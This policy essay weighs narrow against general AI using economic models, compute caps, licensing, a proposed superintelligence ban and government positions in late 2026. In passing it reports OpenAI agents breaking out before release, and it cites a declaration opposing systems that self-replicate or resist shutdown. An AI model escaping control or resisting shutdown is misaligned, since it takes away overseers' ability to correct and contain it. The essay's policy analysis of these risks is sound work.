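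Jones then considers AI that also lengthens life. In this version society decides once whether to use the AI, and all the risk comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With γ at 2, a society offered 10% growth should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because the benefit of consumption has a ceiling. But if the AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200, the limit with 10% growth rises to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, and they directly offset the chance of an early death.

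Many readers will find a limit of 29% far too high. It is this high partly because Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people would disagree and that their limits would be lower. He also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk falls. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online extension of the model, considers pauses and, after a coding error was corrected in 2025, finds that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

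### Acemoglu and Lensman: reasons to wait

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines waiting to adopt a new technology. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. Nobody knows at first whether it will, but the longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. If a disaster does come, some sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back.

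Their example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. They also assume that harm in a sector ranges from one to five times what the new technology produces there, and that half of the sectors using it would be unable to stop. The best policy in this example is to let the least dangerous sectors switch first and the rest later. If the new technology grows 2.6% a year and the old one 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

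If the new technology grows 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong, so faster improvement also increases the possible harm. A few years' delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The formula still implies that adoption should start earlier with faster growth, after roughly 9 years instead of 18. In sectors where possible harm is smaller than output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

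Without regulation, companies would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the harm. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, social media platforms could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even though the effect on democracy could be terrible. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems if officials knew the likely harm in each. A simpler option, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, lets sectors with little potential for harm choose freely whether to use AI and bars the others from using it until a set date.

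In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans uses a different model and finds that, in many scenarios, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability works if the company can pay and someone survives to sue it, which is least likely in the cases Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind. A weakness of Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis is the assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, as Gans argues in his exchange with Acemoglu, some early use is worth the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this possibility for future work.

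Restricting AI by sector is also different from allowing only narrow AI. Under the sandbox, a travel agency could use the most general model on the market, while a power company could not. The new technology in the paper is general-purpose by assumption, and the danger comes from using it. Like other limits on use, a sector limit would not have stopped the OpenAI agents, which broke out before release.

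### How much would narrow AI deliver alone?

Both models compare a powerful new technology with life without it. A government can also choose narrow AI, and how much narrow AI would deliver can change the answer completely.

Jones's second formula can show how much. The calculation keeps γ at 2 and assumes that general AI would bring 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 years. Jones compares this with a world without AI. The other two rows compare it instead with a world that has only narrow AI, assuming that narrow AI carries no risk of extinction and leaves growth at 2%, but lengthens life through better medicine.

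| What society can have without general AI | Highest extinction risk worth accepting for general AI |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy of 100, as Jones assumes | 29% |
| Life expectancy of 133 | 18% |
| Life expectancy of 200 | 4% |

If narrow systems could deliver all of the medical progress, higher consumption would be the only reason left to accept the risk of general AI, and it justifies very little risk. The same logic holds in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where society should adopt the new technology more slowly if the old one improves faster.

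The evidence on science points the other way. If general and specialised models are complements, narrow AI would lengthen lives less by itself than it does in laboratories that also use general models, and the true figure would be nearer the top of the table. A research funder could test this by randomly assigning laboratories either specialised models only or both kinds, then comparing which of their new results other teams had confirmed five years later. The trial would be slow, and many scientists would resent being limited to specialised models, but it would measure an effect that time diaries and GDP figures cannot.

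## Measures that would hold development to narrow systems

A government that has decided to hold AI to narrow systems could prefer narrow tools in its own purchases, license the developers of general models, cap the computing power used in training, or join a prohibition on superintelligence. These measures are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to enforce. A low cap on computing power can be stricter than a ban on superintelligence, because the cap would stop anyone from training successors to today's models, while the ban could leave today's models on sale.

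### Buying narrow tools

A government could apply Relins and Birks's preference rule for police forces to everything it buys. Officials would have to comply, and auditors would check that each office had recorded why no narrow tool was good enough. Private companies could still build, sell and use general models.

Officials could get round the rule by writing broad requirements. If a ministry asks for "an assistant that answers staff questions", it rules out every narrow tool before comparing prices. Staff could also use a chatbot on their own phones. Even full compliance would have little effect on development, because a company that makes 5% of its sales to one government would lose at most 5% of its revenue, which is unlikely to change what it trains next.

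Buyers can also demand more control over the general models they use. In November 2026 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said her government should have, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" to cut off a laboratory's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The switch would work for a model on the developer's servers but not for one that people had downloaded, and using it would also cut off any hospital or bank that relied on the model. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so it would probably need larger buyers to insist on the same term.

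### Licences and liability

A licensing law applies to developers regardless of who their customers are. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a tiered system in which regulators would check safety cases and audits. The rules would be strictest for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, while most narrow systems would face few or none. Aguirre makes an exception for especially risky subjects, suggesting that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

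How restrictive licensing is depends on the evidence the regulator demands. For the top tier, Aguirre wants quantitative guarantees, meaning an estimated probability of failure and a justification for it. Engineers can provide this for many aircraft parts, but nobody can yet do so for a highly capable general model. A regulator that insisted on such guarantees would therefore have to refuse every application, making the licensing law a ban in effect. It might approve nearly all of them if it accepted a well-argued document instead.

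Aguirre would start with liability because licensing systems take years to set up. The developer of a system strong in all three traits would be liable for any harm it caused, even without negligence, and a victim could claim the full sum from any company responsible. Developers of small, weak, narrow or passive systems could apply for a safe harbour, under which they would be liable only if they were at fault. If a general agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital would not have to prove negligence, but it would have to if the culprit were a narrow scheduling program covered by the safe harbour. This would make narrow systems cheaper to insure. Liability would be a much weaker deterrent against catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

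A developer could avoid both measures by training its models abroad and selling access over the internet. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to license AI before development and before release, and to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The threat of exclusion is serious from a market the size of the European Union but weak from a small country, whose own firms might lose more than the developer. A company could also describe a general model as narrow. Michaud and colleagues' pruning experiments suggest this would be hard to disprove, because a model can keep skills its developer meant to remove.

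### Caps on training compute

A cap on compute would limit all developers, which avoids the argument over what counts as narrow. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) described a "Compute Pause Button" that states would operate through licensing, export controls and limits on the chips themselves.

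Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a system and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it, the latter equivalent to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies would report their totals from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards, at first as estimates and later with cryptographic proof from the chips. The chips could also be used to verify their location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. Narrow systems would be exempt from strict liability but not from the cap, though few would need an exemption from it. By Aguirre's figure, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4.

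The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a much lower limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

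The table shows how each plan would treat a new training run the same size as some familiar ones. It leaves out Aguirre's licensing rules, which would apply separately.

| Model | Training compute | MIRI draft | Aguirre's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | About 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | No approval needed | Allowed |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | Needs approval | Allowed |
| ESM3 | About 10²⁴ FLOP | At the limit | Allowed |
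| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Allowed |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited | Allowed, with reporting |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ FLOP | Prohibited if above 10²⁴ | Allowed, with reporting above 10²⁵ |
| Leading models, by Sacks's estimate | About 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibited | At the limit |

Neither Aguirre's cap nor the MIRI limit separates narrow systems from general ones. Aguirre's cap would permit most or all of the general models now on sale, so the liability and licensing rules would have to steer developers towards narrow systems. The MIRI limit would stop new frontier models. A company could still train a small chatbot with the inspectors' consent, but a protein model slightly larger than ESM3 would need an exemption.

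The MIRI draft provides for such exemptions by letting the agreement's technical body authorise larger runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. The body could also presume approval for such work between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. But the draft has no test for whether a system is narrow. If a company applied to train a "medical" language model that answers questions on any subject a doctor might raise, the director-general would have to decide whether it was a medical tool or a general model. The United States and China could each veto the decision. This guards against careless exemptions, but it also lets either country block a competitor's drug research.

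The draft would let people keep using existing models and adapt them within the limit on further training. The parcel company would use 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train a 70-billion-parameter model on its customers' letters, so it would need no permission. Allowing this would preserve many of the narrow tools that a ban on training would otherwise remove, at least until the underlying models became outdated.

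Better methods would weaken both caps by reducing the computation needed for a given capability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today will need 10²⁴ in just under four years. At threefold a year, the rate in the MIRI paper, this would take a little over six years. The caps are a thousandfold apart, so the stricter one, which now looks extreme, would then permit what the looser one permits today.

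People could also cheat by linking small clusters of chips. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored sites. At full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such clusters in different buildings could do it in about a week if they could train one model together over the internet. The chips would cost roughly $50 million. Linking the clusters would break the rules, but inspectors would have to discover it.

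### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stresses that the statement calls for a global ban rather than the temporary pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

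The statement does not specify who would judge whether the two conditions have been met. A body like the UN's scientific panel could report on scientific consensus without exceeding its mandate, since describing what researchers agree on is not a recommendation. Public support is harder to judge, because voters in one country may favour superintelligence while those in another oppose it, and both would bear the consequences. The first condition is also difficult because researchers may not agree that superintelligence is controllable until they have studied systems fairly close to it.

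The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions. It also opposes designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself without human involvement or resist shutdown, and calls for review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control.

A ban on superintelligence alone would not hold development to narrow systems. Every general-purpose model on the market could stay there, and a company could build AGI if it stopped short of superintelligence. Everyone with the means to build superintelligence would have to comply, but an inspector could not test in advance whether a model would be superintelligent, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

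The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build it. Inspectors therefore do not have to prove intent. A university team that exceeded the limit while building a translation program would face the same presumption as a secret weapons project.

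Limits on training would not be enough, because researchers could find ways to reach the same abilities with less compute. Scher and colleagues therefore want states to prohibit research that advances general AI or undermines the monitoring. They cite an estimate that the transformer design cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in one step. They call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. Work on safe narrow systems would continue, but it could also advance general AI. The transformer spread from text to proteins, which suggests that a better training method for protein models may also improve language models.

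### How governments could lose the option

Many governments will not want these measures now but may want to be able to adopt them later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines what could make later restraint impossible. Barnett helped write the MIRI draft and starts from a similar plan, so the analysis applies less to governments that would rely mainly on liability.

He identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. Five are almost impossible to reverse:

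- continued progress in algorithms
- new methods that need far less training compute, or that gain ability by running a model for longer
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI that can keep itself running without people

Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could help build a more harmful successor, so a system that automates AI research may count even if it cannot hurt anyone directly. All five involve knowledge or software that people can copy, and a parliament can't make researchers forget a better algorithm. By contrast, Barnett rates lobbying by AI companies, refusal of inspections and weak enforcement as reversible. A parliament can, for example, change its policy on inspections later.

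Most AI computing power is in a few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. If smuggling and ordinary sales spread enough chips around the world, they would be difficult to find. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run the finished model. A state that waits until a dangerous model exists therefore has to monitor far more sites than one that stops the training.

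Barnett recommends five steps that he thinks would cost relatively little today:

1. Find and track existing AI chips, and require new ones to report their location.
2. Keep chip production concentrated, partly by controlling exports of manufacturing equipment.
3. Develop ways to tell from a chip whether it is training a model or running one.
4. Require developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and protect whistleblowers.
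5. Start exchanging information with rival states, above all between the United States and China.

The third and fourth steps are the easiest to defend. Governments would want the research and the reports even if they never restricted anything, and some already require incident reports. The first two steps would burden countries outside the supply chain more than Barnett suggests. He advises limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and giving them access through the cloud, which would deepen the dependence on foreign suppliers that worries India's economists. Shared regional data centres might reduce that dependence because countries would own part of the hardware, and inspectors would also have fewer places to visit.

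He argues for acting early because nobody will know until afterwards which chip sale or algorithm made it too late to act. This is a good reason to start collecting information but a weaker one for costly restrictions, because a government could use it to justify almost any measure at almost any time.

### Objections to enforcement

Critics of a ban often argue that rivals would continue development. Scher and colleagues agree that this would happen if only one country imposed a ban. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an American-Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. They propose a coalition led by both countries, with export controls and sanctions against states that stay out. Barnett adds that extreme cases might require military force.

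Scher and colleagues cite arms control as a precedent, but its record is mixed. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that a single successful violation of their proposed agreement could be fatal, so it would have to work better than the treaty they took as a model. A threat of force could also start the kind of war the agreement is partly meant to prevent.

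Developers cannot recall weights they have published. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The MIRI draft lets people keep running such models and limits only how far they can retrain them. This is reasonable while the models are not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, but that may change. If open-weight models keep trailing the leading ones by no more than a year, a downloadable model could by September 2027 help with chemical and biological weapons as much as Anthropic's model could a year earlier, and further limits on training would not remove it.

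It is hard to prove that a model has been deleted, even if it was never published, because training spreads copies over many chips and developers save versions along the way. A laboratory could destroy every copy and still be unable to convince a rival government that it had done so.

Verification would be intrusive, and a lower cap would make it more so. Aguirre's plan mostly concerns a few chip companies and large data centres, and monitoring could be limited to compute totals, without access to data or models. The MIRI draft would give states 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, inspectors could examine training code and data, and officials would interview researchers. Hospitals and banks would have good reason to worry about their records. The draft would restrict copying and require access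 to be logged, but neither measure would stop foreign inspectors from remembering sensitive material they had seen.

Better chips might eventually make some inspections unnecessary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure mechanisms that competent states could not easily defeat. But such chips would do little to expose secret research on algorithms. Interviews might help while only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do that research, since a secret programme that hired many of them would attract attention. Once AI systems can do the research, a government could run a secret programme with hardly any human researchers.

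A ban could also concentrate power. The MIRI draft's executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, and an Indian team would need approval from both countries' inspectors for a narrow crop model above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is far off, the ban would give two governments a veto over much of the world's AI research to guard against a distant danger.

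As a partial remedy, Aguirre suggests that chips could require regular permission to keep working, with signatures needed from several governors. No single company or state could then switch off everyone else's chips. The governors would still have to agree on who could join them.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

None of the main international initiatives of autumn 2026 asks states to build only narrow systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) comes closest to creating the mechanisms that such a limit would need. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on September 21. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance and "convene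 states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories do not say what the states should do after convening.

According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries joined at the launch. The list includes Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, along with the president of the European Commission, but not the United States or China.

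In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), made in Paris on November 9, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that accepting the principles should be a condition of market access. If a large market adopted that condition, accepting them would start to work like a licence to sell there.

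At the Bridgetown summit on November 23, where Mottley asked for her kill switch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework to manage AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs to give poorer countries basic computing power. Finland's minister said the summit had heeded the Finnish-Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the timetable.

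The US government has preferred voluntary commitments from its own companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29 President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits would be independent and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outside audits go somewhat further than self-policing, but a company can leave a voluntary accord if an audit goes badly. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

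Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He has not embraced legal limits. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's bad elements need careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

Trump's position on cooperation with China has shifted several times. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. By early October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint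 guardrails". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) notes that he gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control. The US treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no written statement of this.

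The incident channel is close to Barnett's fifth step, if both sides use it. A cap on training would require much more, including each country's inspectors in the other's data centres.

Companies may still legally develop general-purpose models in both countries, as well as in the European Union, India and Australia, though their duties differ. These five jurisdictions include the main developers of frontier models but exclude most of the world's legal systems, so this comparison doesn't show whether some smaller state has limited development to narrow AI by law.
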